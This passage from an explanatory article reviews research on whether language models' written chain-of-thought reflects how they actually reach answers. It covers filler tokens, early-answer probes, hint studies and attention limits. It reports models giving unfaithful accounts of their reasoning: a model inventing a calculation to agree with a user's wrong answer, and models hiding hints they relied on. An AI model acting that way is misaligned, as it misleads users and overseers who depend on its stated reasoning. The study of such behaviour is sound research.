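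Wang and Wei conclude that a finished rationale helps mainly through its words and their close neighbours, and much less through the progression of the argument. The evidence is good for the multiple-choice questions, but a short phrase can state the conclusion of an argument. A rationale for a medical question might contain "rules out pneumonia", three words that may be the result of several steps. A model that reads the phrase can use the conclusion without repeating those steps, but the model that wrote it may have needed them.

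The results also differ from Liu's. When Wang and Wei removed more and more text from the end, accuracy declined steadily. If the model relied on the last line, one would expect a sudden drop. An experimenter can recognise the effect of local wording by the combination of this steady decline, high accuracy after shuffling sentences, a clear loss after shuffling words, and a substantial recovery with short blocks.

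### More positions, but no more depth

In the second case, the tokens have no content relevant to the question. Researchers call such tokens filler. An example is a dot, which only gives the model another position at which to compute.

Suppose a model has to determine whether any three numbers in a long list add up to zero. It can check different combinations at different dots, since no check depends on another, and then collect the results at the answer position. Dots can't help in the same way with a series of 1,000 swaps, because extra positions add no depth.

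Early language models did not benefit from filler text unless developers trained them to use it. Lanham and colleagues (2023) found no benefit from dots, and Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024), in *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, noted that Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 did no better with filler than when answering directly. They warned against assuming that this would hold for larger models. In their own experiments, small transformers learned to use filler. Brauer and colleagues point out in their review of the work that this happened only when the training included worked reasoning that could be divided into parallel parts.

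In *Think Before You Speak* (2023), Goyal, Ji and colleagues added a pause token to the vocabulary and had the model process several of these before answering. Models trained with pause tokens from the start improved on a range of tests, but adding the tokens only during fine-tuning gave mixed results. *Thinking Without Words* (2026) extends the idea with abstract tokens that have no meaning in human language but are meant to serve as the model's reasoning.

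### Filler in recent models

In 2025, researchers began to report gains from filler without any special training. *Expanding Computation Spaces of LLMs at Inference Time* (2025) found improvements of up to 12.4 percentage points on general and scientific multiple-choice questions. Smaller models benefited from almost any kind of filler, while models that could already do the task gained less. The type of token still mattered, since more than 64 padding tokens, which normally only fill unused space, severely reduced the performance of all but one model.

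Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research tested Claude Opus 4.5 on competition problems without reasoning and found that repeating the question could also help. The repeated text is relevant to the problem but adds no reasoning. It may help because the causal mask prevents positions early in the first copy from attending to the end of the question, while every position in the second copy can attend to the entire first copy. In Greenblatt's later tests on questions that require three facts in succession, counting to 300 raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 18% to 34%.

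Brauer and colleagues found similar gains in open models, whose hidden states they could also examine. On systems of equations, filler raised the accuracy of DeepSeek V3 from 31.1% to 61.0% and that of Kimi K2 from 18.4% to 36.4%. On questions like the one about Mozart's age plus 93, DeepSeek V3 improved from 54% to about 72%. Dots, numbers and the alphabet worked about equally well, but scrambled sequences helped less. Filler before the question did not help on these tasks, as one would expect if the filler positions have to attend to the question.

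The equations can also be used to check serial depth. Solving one takes several dependent steps, and Brauer and colleagues used the logit lens to see in which layers the intermediate values appeared. Without filler, the values appeared one after another in successive layers at the answer position. With 25 dots, they appeared in the same order of layers but were spread over the dots. The model seems to have carried out the same short chain of steps across more positions, although this comparison covers only one task and one model.

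Baherwani and colleagues tested 13 models on multiplying four-digit numbers and on problems of their own with nested operations. The models gave an immediate answer, with or without the numbers from 1 to 100 before it. The table shows some of the results.

| Model | Nested operations, without filler | With filler | Multiplication, without filler | With filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.8% | 57.0% | 71.8% | 81.8% |
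| Gemini 3 Flash | 51.0% | 61.7% | 96.0% | 97.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.5% | 32.7% | 70.6% | 77.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 13.6% | 14.1% | 77.0% | 82.7% |
| Qwen3-235B | 11.0% | 9.7% | 69.6% | 69.2% |

Claude Opus 4.6 appeared to gain 30 points on the nested operations, but that figure is less reliable because the experimenters couldn't insert the filler themselves and relied on the model to write it.

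DeepSeek and Llama gained only on multiplication, the more parallel of the two tasks. Claude and Gemini also gained on nested operations, but the chains of operations are short, and the filler may have helped them use depth they already had. A gain from filler therefore doesn't prove that a task is parallel, and the limit should appear only in chains too long for one forward pass.

### When filler helps without computing anything

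Filler might raise accuracy even if the model calculates nothing at those positions, because the extra tokens also change the distances between other tokens and the distribution of attention, and may signal what kind of reply to give. Such a signal can have a large effect. Qwen3.5-397B's high accuracy on multiplication fell to almost zero when the filler consisted of words for things such as animals or colours, because the model wrote long replies instead of using the short answer format.

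Baherwani and colleagues directly tested whether the filler positions do useful computation by preventing them from attending to anything before them. Qwen3-235B still benefited from the filler on multiplication problems without worked examples. The filler positions had no access to the numbers in the question, so they can't have helped to multiply them.

Brauer and colleagues' transplants of keys and values support the opposite conclusion for their tasks. They paired equation problems that had the same arithmetic but a different intermediate value, and moved the keys and values at 100 dots from one problem's run to the other's. The transplant raised the other problem's answer from rank 236 to rank 15 among the model's possible answers. The model gave that exact answer in only 6.4% of cases, so it also had other information to draw on. In the questions that add two facts, transplanting the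 keys and values at only the 12 positions where one of the facts was most readable produced 93% of the effect of transplanting them at all the positions.

An experimenter needs more than one result to show that a model computes at filler positions. Accuracy should rise even when the filler is the same for every question. The gain should disappear when the filler can't attend to the question; if it remains, something other than computation at the filler positions is causing it. Replacing the hidden content at those positions with hidden content from another question should also shift the model's answer towards that question's answer.

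The same tests apply to ordinary reasoning text. If a row of dots of the same length helps as much as the text does, the wording isn't needed for the benefit, though the model may still have used it.

### Training on irrelevant traces

Training can also teach a model to write long texts unrelated to the question. Stechly, Valmeekam and colleagues studied this in *Beyond Semantics* (2025) by training transformers to find paths through mazes. Before giving the path, the models wrote a trace of A*, a standard search algorithm that explores the most promising squares first. Each step of A* follows fixed rules, so a program could check whether a trace was valid.

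Models trained on correct traces found many more paths than models trained on the paths alone, but they often gave a correct path after an invalid trace. The researchers then trained other models on traces from different mazes but kept the correct path as the answer. These models performed about as well as those trained on correct traces, and sometimes better, including on types of maze that were not in the training data.

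A trace for another maze can't contain the steps that lead to the right path through this one. The benefit must have come from something else, such as the extra positions or an effect of the longer texts on training, but the experiment doesn't show which. It also doesn't show that the models trained on correct traces ignored them, since those traces, unlike the irrelevant ones, had content that could help a model find the path.

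To test whether a trained model needs the content of its trace, an experimenter can replace the trace with one from a different maze and make the model answer immediately. If the answer stays correct, the model doesn't need the content. The experimenter should then test the model with no trace at all, since a drop in accuracy would show that having some text there still matters.

Baherwani and colleagues observed this pattern in a model they trained. They gave Qwen3-235B two GSM8K questions at once and rewarded it for answering the second correctly, but penalised it if its reasoning about the first contained anything relevant to the second. The trained model filled the first reasoning section with text that had no useful content and answered 96.5% of the second questions correctly. Deleting that text lowered accuracy to 94.4%, but putting a single random token in its place restored accuracy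 completely. One token can't replace a hidden calculation spread over a whole text, so the model apparently needed only a sign that the first reasoning section was there.

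## When the answer is settled before the reasoning is written

To judge whether "Kylian Mbappe went in studs up" is a plausible sentence, a model needs to know only that Mbappé is a footballer and that footballers sometimes tackle with their studs showing. It may be able to combine these facts in one forward pass, before it writes any reasoning. If it then writes three sentences about Mbappé and answers yes, those sentences may have contributed nothing to the answer. A bypass occurs when a model writes out reasoning but reaches its answer by the direct route, without using that reasoning.

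A model can bypass its written reasoning when the hidden states at the end of the question already favour one answer. The answer position can attend directly to those states, however much text comes in between. These states also influence which words the model writes, so the text tends to support the favoured answer. The text and the answer then agree because they share a cause, rather than because the text led to the answer.

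A model's early leaning can also affect its final answer through the written reasoning. For example, a model that leans toward yes may write an argument for yes and then rely on it. The reasoning can also reverse the leaning. Finding the answer in the hidden states before the reasoning starts therefore doesn't show whether the reasoning affected the final answer.

### Predicting the answer from the prompt

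Researchers look for early answers with probes, which are simple classifiers trained on hidden states. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) used the hidden state at the colon in "Let's think step by step:", the last token before the reasoning. They averaged these states over the questions the model went on to answer "yes", and separately over those it went on to answer "no". They then scored each new question by how closely its hidden state aligned with the direction of the difference between the two averages.

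The table shows how well the scores predicted the answers that two models gave after reasoning. AUC is the probability that a random "yes" case gets a higher score than a random "no" case, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| Task | Gemma 2 9B, accuracy without → with reasoning | AUC | Qwen 2.5 7B, accuracy without → with reasoning | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting anachronisms | 87.4% → 87.8% | 0.999 | 75.2% → 87.0% | 1.000 |
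| Judging social behaviour | 89.8% → 88.6% | 0.996 | 87.0% → 86.4% | 0.998 |
| Plausible sentences about sport | 77.8% → 89.0% | 0.956 | 79.6% → 87.0% | 0.961 |
| Logical deduction | 65.4% → 89.6% | 0.878 | 78.4% → 88.6% | 0.778 |

The answers were hardest to predict in logical deduction, where reasoning generally helped most. But on anachronisms, the probe predicted Qwen's answers almost perfectly, yet reasoning raised Qwen's accuracy by 12 points. This doesn't fit the idea that the model simply bypassed its written reasoning. The hidden states may have determined which answer the reasoning would reach, while the model still needed the reasoning to produce it.

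Cox and colleagues then added a multiple of the direction to the hidden states while the model wrote. This technique, called steering, often reversed the answer, and more often than adding an equally long vector in an unrelated direction. One model steered towards "yes" wrote that Lionel Messi is a basketball player and used this to support its new answer. In other cases, the model stated true facts and drew a conclusion that didn't follow from them. The experiment shows that the direction influences the answer, but not that the hidden state before the reasoning had fixed the answer, because the steering continued at every token the model wrote.

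Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, found similar early signs when a reasoning model decides whether to call an external tool. A probe could predict the decision with high confidence before the model began its reply, and in some cases before it produced any reasoning tokens. Steering reversed 7% to 79% of decisions, depending on the model and the test. After a reversal, the model often justified the new decision in its reasoning instead of arguing against it.

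### Sums that the model works out as it writes

Most of Cox and colleagues' tasks require knowledge that a model can retrieve quickly. *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT* (Kudo, Aoki and colleagues, 2026) used arithmetic problems in which one result depends on another. In "A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3, A = ?", the model must find B before A. Worked examples in the prompt showed the models how to write out the steps, ending in "A = 1 + 5, A = 6", and they solved nearly all the problems this way.

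Kudo and colleagues trained a separate probe for each variable at every token position and layer. This table shows the highest accuracy that any of these probes reached before and during the reasoning of Qwen2.5-7B:

| Problem | Value to predict | Operations needed | Before the reasoning | During the reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A = 1 + B, B = 2 | A (answer) | 1 | 35.8% | 100% |
| A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3 | B (intermediate) | 1 | 50.5% | 100% |
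| A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3 | A (answer) | 2 | 17.9% | 97.4% |
| A = 1 + B, B = 2 + C, C = 1 + 2 | A (answer) | 3 | 18.1% | 100% |

Even 17.9% probably overstates what the model had worked out about the two-step answer. Six of the nine models tested on that problem had almost exactly this figure, which suggests that the probes were only predicting the most common digits. Values that needed only one operation were partly readable in advance, and Qwen2.5-32B reached 67.4% for B. During the reasoning, each value became readable a few tokens before the model wrote it. The values of equations that the answer didn't need never became reliably readable.

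The researchers then used patching to test which positions the answer depended on. They kept the written solution fixed and replaced the hidden states at one equation, four layers at a time, with those from another problem. Patching states in the written solution could change the final answer to the other problem's answer, but patching states in the question had little effect. The states that mattered were mostly in the current equation or in the latest one that supplied a needed value.

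This is good evidence against a bypass on these problems. But the model had already copied the equations into its solution, so the result doesn't show that it could have ignored the question. Kudo and colleagues also chose tasks that should require written steps, and they acknowledge that the results may differ when a model doesn't need those steps.

### Early answers in large reasoning models

Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, compared easy and hard questions in two much larger models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B. They cut the reasoning short at many points and tried to predict each model's final answer in three ways. First, they used a probe on the hidden states from all the positions so far, because probes on a single position performed near chance. Second, they made the model answer immediately. Third, they had another language model read the partial text and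 name an answer only if the text already indicated one.

On MMLU, which consists largely of recall questions, the probe and the immediate answers predicted the final choice well from the start, long before the outside reader could. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, all three methods began near chance and generally improved together. The next table shows the average difference between each internal method's rate of improvement and the reader's. A value near zero means the text revealed the answer about as fast as the answer became available inside the model.

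| Model and questions | Probe compared with reader | Immediate answer compared with reader |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA-Diamond | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS, MMLU | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS, GPQA-Diamond | 0.227 | 0.185 |

Model size mattered too. On MMLU, the probe could decode the full DeepSeek-R1's answer early on. In a distilled version with 1.5 billion parameters, the probe's accuracy started near chance and improved sharply only in the second half of the text.

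Boppana and colleagues call reasoning "performative" when the model keeps deliberating in writing although its hidden states already strongly favour an answer. In 215 of 522 DeepSeek-R1 texts on MMLU, the probe gave its chosen answer at least 90% probability throughout. In one example, a question about the meaning of "New World Order", the model wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, while the probe's prediction stayed the same.

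The gap between probe and reader is a weaker sign of performance than the name suggests. A model that checks every option before naming one will also produce a gap, because the reader can't identify the answer until the text indicates it. Early stopping gives more direct evidence that much of the text was unnecessary for the answer. If DeepSeek-R1 had stopped once the probe was 95% confident, it would have kept 97% of its accuracy on MMLU and used 68% fewer tokens. On GPQA-Diamond, stopping at 80% confidence would also have kept 97% of its accuracy, with half as many tokens.

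Other probes predict only whether the model will be right. *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) reports an average AUC of 0.84 after four reasoning tokens, and *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) reports predicting success before the model writes anything. A probe could predict success by detecting that a question is easy, without detecting what the answer will be, so these results don't show that the model has settled on an answer.

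### When the text overturns an early leaning

Cox and colleagues also tested whether the answers depended on the written reasoning. For each of 20 combinations of model and task, they took 50 correct answers and replaced the reasoning with dots. In 18 combinations, at most 20% of the answers changed. They then added a mistake to the original reasoning so that it implied the opposite answer. On the anachronisms task, this changed more than half of the answers in every model, although the probes had predicted the answers to those questions with an AUC of at least 0.988.

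The models could therefore reach most of these answers without their reasoning, but they still followed a misleading text when given one. The dots test whether the model needs the text, and the misleading text tests whether a text can override the model's early leaning. Neither test measures how much an ordinary text contributes when it agrees with that leaning.

In one combination of model and task, Gemma 2 9B on the sports questions, the answer was easy to predict (the probe's AUC was 0.956) but still depended on the text. The model changed its answer to 52% of the questions when dots replaced its reasoning. Its hidden states may have contained the relevant facts, such as which sport an athlete plays, but the model may have needed the text to apply them.

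An early leaning can also change without an experimenter's intervention. Boppana and colleagues describe a question about what a line of Python 3 code outputs. A probe of DeepSeek-R1's hidden states initially predicted an answer that would be right in Python 2, and its confidence rose to 90%. At step 38, the model wrote about the difference between the two versions, and both the text and the probe's prediction switched to another answer.

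The switch may have started in the text or in the hidden states. On MMLU, after a large shift in the probe's prediction, DeepSeek-R1 was twice as likely as at other times to write that it was reconsidering. In GPT-OSS, such passages tended to come before the shifts. Both patterns depended heavily on how the researchers defined a shift and how many steps they looked ahead, so the order of events is not enough to identify the cause.

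Kudo and colleagues found the opposite failure in Llama3.2-3B. When the model wrote a wrong intermediate value, the probe had often decoded the correct one a few tokens earlier, so the answer a probe decodes is not always the one the model will write.

### Working backwards from a suggested answer

A model may also start from an answer that someone has suggested and construct steps that lead to it. Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) reports this in Claude 3.5 Haiku, the model in the "36 + 59" example. The paper uses circuit tracing, which approximates the model's computation with features that people can often interpret, then traces how the active features influence each other and the next token.

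Researchers compared three similar calculations. In the first, the model had to multiply the square root of 0.64 by 5 and round down. It wrote that the root was 0.8. When the researchers traced the model's internal computation, they found features for the square root of 64, so the model had carried out something like the step it described.

The second calculation used the cosine of 23,423, which the model can't easily work out. The model still wrote down a value as if it had calculated one, but tracing showed no evidence of a calculation.

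In the third, the user added that they had worked out the result by hand and got 4. The model wrote 0.8 for the cosine, which gives 4 when multiplied by 5. The tracing showed that it had used the suggested 4 and the upcoming multiplication to find 0.8. The actual cosine, with the angle in radians, is about 0.755, so the correct result is 3. Anthropic's summary of the work describes such reasoning as an argument "designed to agree with the user rather than to follow logical steps".

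Like the "32" in the triangle problem, the written 0.8 may have affected the answer even though the text misrepresents where the number came from. Changing it to 0.6 would test this. If the model then calculated 3, the hint had affected the original answer through the written number, and if it still answered 4, the hint had affected the answer directly. Circuit tracing examines individual prompts, so these examples also don't show how often models work backwards.

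### Hints that the reasoning doesn't mention

Researchers have used hints to test many more cases, usually by checking only what the model writes. Miles Turpin and colleagues introduced an influential version in 2023. In one of their tests, the correct option in every worked example was (A), which led models to choose (A) for the new question too. The models wrote plausible reasons for the choice without mentioning the pattern.

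In *Reasoning models don't always say what they think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) applied this approach to reasoning models by giving Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 questions with and without hints. When the models used a hint, Claude mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. The models mentioned hints less often on GPQA than on easier questions.

These figures are good evidence that reasoning texts often leave out something that affected the answer. But they measure only whether a text truthfully reports what affected the answer. A text that doesn't mention the hint may still pass on its influence, as Lewis-Lim and colleagues' results with distilled models suggest.

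### Direct and indirect effects of a hint

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, separated the two routes by swapping texts. Let $x$ be the question without the hint and $c$ the reasoning that the model writes for it. Let $x_h$ and $c_h$ be the question with the hint and the reasoning that follows. The model's probability of the hinted answer is $p_h$. Pearl's natural direct effect (NDE) and natural indirect effect (NIE) are then averages over the questions:

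$$\text{NDE} = \mathbb{E}\left[p_h(x_h, c) - p_h(x, c)\right]$$

$$\text{NIE} = \mathbb{E}\left[p_h(x, c_h) - p_h(x, c)\right]$$

The direct effect adds the hint but keeps the old reasoning. The indirect effect leaves the hint out but inserts the reasoning that the hint produced. Unlike the mediation score based on patching, both require only text and output probabilities. These are invented probabilities for a single question:

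| | Reasoning written without the hint | Reasoning written with the hint |
|---|---|---|
| Question without the hint | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| Question with the hint | 0.35 | 0.90 |

The direct effect is 0.35 − 0.10 = 0.25 and the indirect effect is 0.60 − 0.10 = 0.50. Adding the hint and changing the reasoning together raises the probability by 0.80, which is 0.05 more than the sum of the two effects, because the hint and the new text reinforce each other.

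Zaman and Srivastava tested three small models on three sets of multiple-choice questions, using three kinds of hint: a Stanford professor's opinion, the answer in the prompt's metadata, and black squares marking the answer. In at least 80% of the cases where the hint changed the model's answer, the reasoning did not mention the hint, so the usual test would classify most of these texts as unfaithful.

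With the professor hint, the texts that didn't mention it still had a clear indirect effect in every combination of model and question set. Whether the direct or indirect effect was larger depended on the model and the questions. The direct effect was larger on two question sets for Gemma 3 4B, while the indirect effect was larger on two for Llama 3 8B. The direct effect was generally larger when the metadata gave the answer, and the indirect effect was generally larger when black squares marked it.

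A larger Llama model, with 70 billion parameters, also showed indirect effects. Qwen3-32B, a reasoning model, showed an indirect effect with the professor hint on one of two question sets. With the metadata hint, its indirect effect was negative on both sets, so the text the model wrote with the hint present made the hinted answer less likely when the hint was absent.

These results refute the claim that a text has no influence if it doesn't mention the hint, but the hint could still have settled the answer before the text was written. Some of the texts stated an answer, and a model could copy it without using the reasons given for it, as Liu's small models copied the last number. To find out whether the reasons mattered, an experimenter could remove every statement of the answer from $c_h$ and measure the indirect effect again.

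The language model that checked whether a text mentioned the hint was also unreliable. Compared with human labels, its precision was 36% and its recall was 31%. Zaman and Srivastava therefore repeated two of their other tests using only texts that contained none of the hint's words, and their conclusions held.

They also suggest that many texts omit the hint because the texts are incomplete, and that sampling more of them would reveal it. With 16 samples per question, the chance that at least one of Gemma's texts mentioned the professor hint was close to 90%. But if samples were independent and equally likely to mention it, a rate of only 13% per text would produce that result. For the other two hints, more samples made little difference in the small models. Someone who reads just one text would still usually find no mention of the hint.

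### How difficulty changes the balance

The hints in these studies are easy to use, since the model only has to copy a letter. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, argued in 2025 that this limits what the studies show. It repeated the test with hints that took several steps to decode, and found that models that used them almost always revealed this in their reasoning. The models needed the written reasoning to decode the hint, so they could not easily go straight from the hint to the answer.

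This also helps explain why Chen, Benton and colleagues found that models mentioned hints less often on harder questions. A hint that gives away the answer to a difficult science question is no harder to use than one for an easy question. A model may even be more likely to use it, because the difficult question is harder to solve without a hint.

Without hints, the written reasoning usually has more influence on the answer when the question is harder. Jia and Mu found this even among 29 MMLU subjects, which all have the same format. An altered reasoning step led Gemma to a wrong answer in 7.5% of cases in high-school psychology and 53.7% in global facts. Across their experiments with Gemma, difficulty accounted for 98.8% of the variation their statistical model explained, and the type of alteration for 0.8%.

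A question can be difficult for different reasons. In nested arithmetic, the model may need its written intermediate results. Questions about global facts mostly require recall, so a false statement may mislead a model that has no firm answer of its own. Replacing the reasoning with dots can distinguish these cases. Accuracy should fall sharply on the arithmetic and much less on the global facts, even though misleading text can change the answer in both.

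Difficulty also depends on the whole prompt, including any hint, so an experimenter should leave the hint in when measuring how often the model gives the same answer without writing any reasoning first. If it nearly always does, it doesn't need the reasoning for that answer, however hard the question would be without the hint.

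## When earlier reasoning can no longer be read

A model may fail to use an earlier line of its reasoning that it needs. In a text of 100,000 tokens, a line such as "9 left" near the beginning competes for attention with everything the model has written since. Some designs prevent most layers from reading that far back. Software may also delete the line's keys and values to save memory, or remove the text itself before the next question. The 9 can still affect the answer if the model has repeated it in a line it can still read, but how well this works depends on how the original was lost.

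### How length dilutes attention

The weights in an attention head add up to one, so a head that reads a longer text has to divide the same total among more tokens. Suppose that $n$ tokens are available, that $n-1$ of them have the same score $c$, and that the "9" has the higher score $c + D$. The weight of the "9" is then

$$\frac{e^{c+D}}{e^{c+D} + (n-1)e^{c}} = \frac{e^{D}}{e^{D} + n - 1}$$

The table gives this weight for a lead of $D = 8$, along with the lead that would keep the weight at 0.75.

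| Tokens in the text | Weight with a lead of 8 | Lead needed for a weight of 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.75 | 8.0 |
| 10,000 | 0.23 | 10.3 |
| 100,000 | 0.03 | 12.6 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.003 | 14.9 |

Every tenfold increase in length requires an extra lead of about 2.3, the natural logarithm of 10. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) derives the same logarithmic requirement. According to the paper, attention in long texts often spreads over many tokens or stays on the most recent part, unless an obvious keyword points to the earlier passage.

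Measurements roughly agree with the formula. If all tokens had the same expected score, the first 100 tokens would get 10% of the attention in a text of 1,000 tokens and 1% in a text of 10,000. *LaPA²* (2025) measured how much attention models gave to a fixed opening passage as they wrote, and a curve of this shape fitted the decline well. The passage contained instructions, not reasoning, but softmax applies the same calculation to both.

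Repeating a result partly makes up for dilution. *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025) covers the case in which $k$ tokens share the high score. Together they get a weight of $ke^D/(ke^D + n - k)$, so in a 100,000-token text, ten statements of the 9 would get about 0.23, compared with 0.03 for a single statement.

### Sharper scores and several heads

A model can learn to give relevant tokens a larger lead, and developers can change the attention formula. *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026) attributes retrieval failures in texts of around a million tokens to dilution. One remedy it discusses is multiplying all scores by a constant times the logarithm of the text's length. If this gives the "9" a lead of 8 in a text of 1,000 tokens, the lead grows to 13.3 at 100,000 tokens. The weight on the "9" then rises from 0.75 to 0.86, whereas it would fall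 to 0.03 if the lead stayed at 8.

*Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* replaces softmax with a function called entmax, which can give tokens a weight of exactly zero. In one common version, a token that scores at least 2 higher than every other token gets all the weight, however long the text is. The risk is that a token whose score is slightly too low gets no weight.

Having several heads also helps, because each head's attention weights sum to one separately. In the counting experiment by Shan and colleagues, some heads concentrated on the next unlisted record while the model was reasoning. One such head can retrieve a number even if all the others spread their attention widely. When several heads each copy a little of the same value, their outputs can also add up to a stronger signal.

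Even a weight of 0.03 can be enough, so a low weight alone doesn't prove that the model has lost the information. Suppose that all the values have equal length and that those of the other 99,999 tokens point in random directions. These nearly cancel out, and their weighted sum is only about 0.003 times as long as a single value. The contribution of the "9" is then roughly nine times as large, and later layers could amplify it. Real values aren't random, so the advantage may be much smaller.

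### Attention sinks

Many heads give much of their weight to the first token of the text, whatever that token is. Researchers call such a token an attention sink. A head's weights must add up to one, so the weight has to go somewhere even when no token is relevant. If the sink's value is close to zero, like the toy value of the first token in the egg example, a head that puts most of its weight there adds almost nothing to the hidden state.

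The causal mask makes the first token a convenient attention sink. As *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) explains, every later position can attend to the first token, while it cannot receive information from any other. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* that sinks are useful because they limit mixing. If every head in every layer averaged over many tokens, the hidden states at different positions would become too similar.

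A sink still reduces the attention left for other tokens. If it takes half of a head's weight, the share of the "9" falls from 0.75 to 0.37 in the text of 1,000 tokens and from 0.03 to about 0.014 in the text of 100,000. *FocuSFT* (2026) reports that 13.5% of a model's attention went to the content of its context after standard fine-tuning, compared with 41.4% after the paper's training method. The other 86.5% was not necessarily wasted, because some heads may have had no information to retrieve.

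Sinks also complicate attention measurements. The survey *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) warns that simple attention plots make the first token look important when it isn't. An experimenter who compares attention to the question with attention to the reasoning should leave out the sink, because it would otherwise count towards the prompt.

### Finding earlier steps in long reasoning

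The first research on long texts used documents that the model had not written. In 2023, researchers reported that models used information at the beginning or end of a long prompt better than information in the middle, an effect known as "lost in the middle". *FocuSFT* describes the corresponding pattern in attention, which is higher at both ends of the text whether or not the content there is relevant.

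A line that was recent when a model wrote it may be in the middle of its reasoning 20,000 tokens later. In June 2025, *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning* still called it an open question whether the position effects found in document retrieval also occur in long reasoning. It found that many failures start with a flaw in the first steps. This suggests that early text keeps its influence, since a mistake that later lines didn't depend on would do little harm. But the influence may have passed from line to line without the model reading the first steps again.

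*LongReasonArena* (2025) tested retrieval more directly in the reasoning model QwQ. One task was to find two numbers in a list that add up to a target. With the list 3, 8, 5, 11 and a target of 16, a model that reaches the 11 has to check whether a 5 appeared earlier, and where. QwQ sometimes found the right pair but gave the wrong positions, or missed that the number it needed had already appeared. A wider analysis of wrong answers also found forgotten conclusions and misreadings of earlier text.

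Models can usually manage such a check when it is their only task on a long input. According to *LongReasonArena*, they often fail when they must repeat it many times while updating intermediate results. Even a small failure rate adds up over many look-ups, as in Shan and colleagues' counting task. QwQ is an early reasoning model, and newer ones may retrieve their steps more reliably.

*Reasoning Fails Where Step Flow Breaks* (2026) estimated how much each step influences later ones and found that this influence was broad and long-range in correct texts but mostly local in incorrect ones. This is only a correlation. A model may make a mistake because it stopped using earlier steps, or it may stop using them because they no longer apply after a mistake.

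Models can sometimes read far back. In the problem about the base-16 number, blocking the sentence that first mentioned a leading zero changed the model's predictions more than 50 sentences later. To tell a retrieval failure from a bypass, an experimenter can repeat the exact earlier line just before the answer. If the answer improves, the model needed the line and had failed to use it. Repeating an irrelevant line of the same length serves as a control.

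### Sliding windows

With full attention, every position can attend to every earlier one. A sliding window saves computation and memory by limiting a layer's attention to the most recent tokens. Information from further back can then arrive only through positions inside the window that already contain it.

If the attention window is 1,024 tokens, each layer can copy a fact at most 1,024 tokens forward, and the next layer can copy it onward from there. A fact 5,000 tokens before the answer therefore needs at least five layers to reach the answer position, because four layers can move it at most 4,096 tokens and five can move it up to 5,120. In general, a distance of $d$ tokens and a window of $w$ tokens require at least $d/w$ layers, rounded up.

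This is only a lower limit. Each relay position has to pick up the fact before the model needs it, and the hidden states there must also hold everything else the position has to represent. Information that first appears in a late layer can't travel as far. With six layers left, it can move at most 6,144 tokens.

Developers therefore often combine windowed layers with full-attention layers. Gemma 3, for example, has a few layers without a window, which can still read a distant line directly. In a model with only windowed layers, the most reliable way to keep a result is to write it again, so that every position in the next window can read it directly.

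Software can also impose a window on a model trained with full attention by deleting old entries from the key-value cache. If it deletes the first token's entry, predictions become drastically worse because the heads lose their attention sink. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* describes a remedy called StreamingLLM, which always keeps the entries for the first few tokens and the most recent ones. The model can then keep writing fluently at any length, but it still can't read the text in between.

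### Learned selection and fixed-size states

Learned sparse attention keeps the whole text available but attends to only part of it at each step. A scoring component ranks the earlier tokens or blocks of text, and the attention head computes softmax over only the highest-ranked ones. *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* considers a version that scores each document in a collection and keeps a shortlist.

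Selection counteracts dilution if it keeps the relevant token. If it picks 2,000 of 100,000 tokens and these include the "9" with its lead of 8, the attention weight on the "9" is 0.60 instead of 0.03. If the "9" is left out, its weight is zero. When the selection is repeated for each new token, a line left out for one token can still be read for a later one. Restating the line gives the scoring component another copy to select.

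Recurrent layers work differently, because they keep no separate record of each token. They compress everything so far into a state of fixed size. Linear attention is one design of this kind, and in a simple version the state is a matrix $S$ that the layer updates with each token's key and value:

$$S_t = \lambda S_{t-1} + k_t v_t^{T}$$

The layer reads the state by computing $S_t^{T} q_t$. If the query matches one stored key and is perpendicular to all the others, the result is proportional to that key's value. If the keys overlap, the result mixes their values. Keys with 128 numbers can have at most 128 mutually perpendicular directions, so some keys in a long text must overlap.

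The factor $\lambda$ determines how quickly old content fades. With $\lambda = 0.999$, less than 1% of a token's contribution remains after 5,000 more tokens. Many designs let the model learn what to keep and forget, but the state stays the same size. With keys and values of 128 numbers each, the state holds 16,384 numbers, whereas an ordinary attention head stores 25.6 million for a text of 100,000 tokens.

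*Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) treats the resources needed for a long cache and the dilution of attention as separate problems, and points to linear attention as a solution to the first. Linear attention has no softmax to dilute the weights, but a small state can still make exact retrieval harder. Writing "9 left" again adds it to the state at full strength, which can preserve the result when the state has almost lost it. The model has to restate the result while it can still recover the 9 from the state or work it out again from the question.

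### Deleting cache entries during reasoning

Eviction methods limit the cache's memory use during long reasoning by deleting entries that seem unimportant. *AvoKV-E* (2026) compares several of these methods. One of them, R-KV, selects entries every 128 tokens, using a score that combines recent attention with redundancy. Any such rule relies on a prediction of what the model will need later. If the model leaves the egg problem to check another part of its work, the "9" may get little attention and be deleted just before the model needs it for the multiplication.

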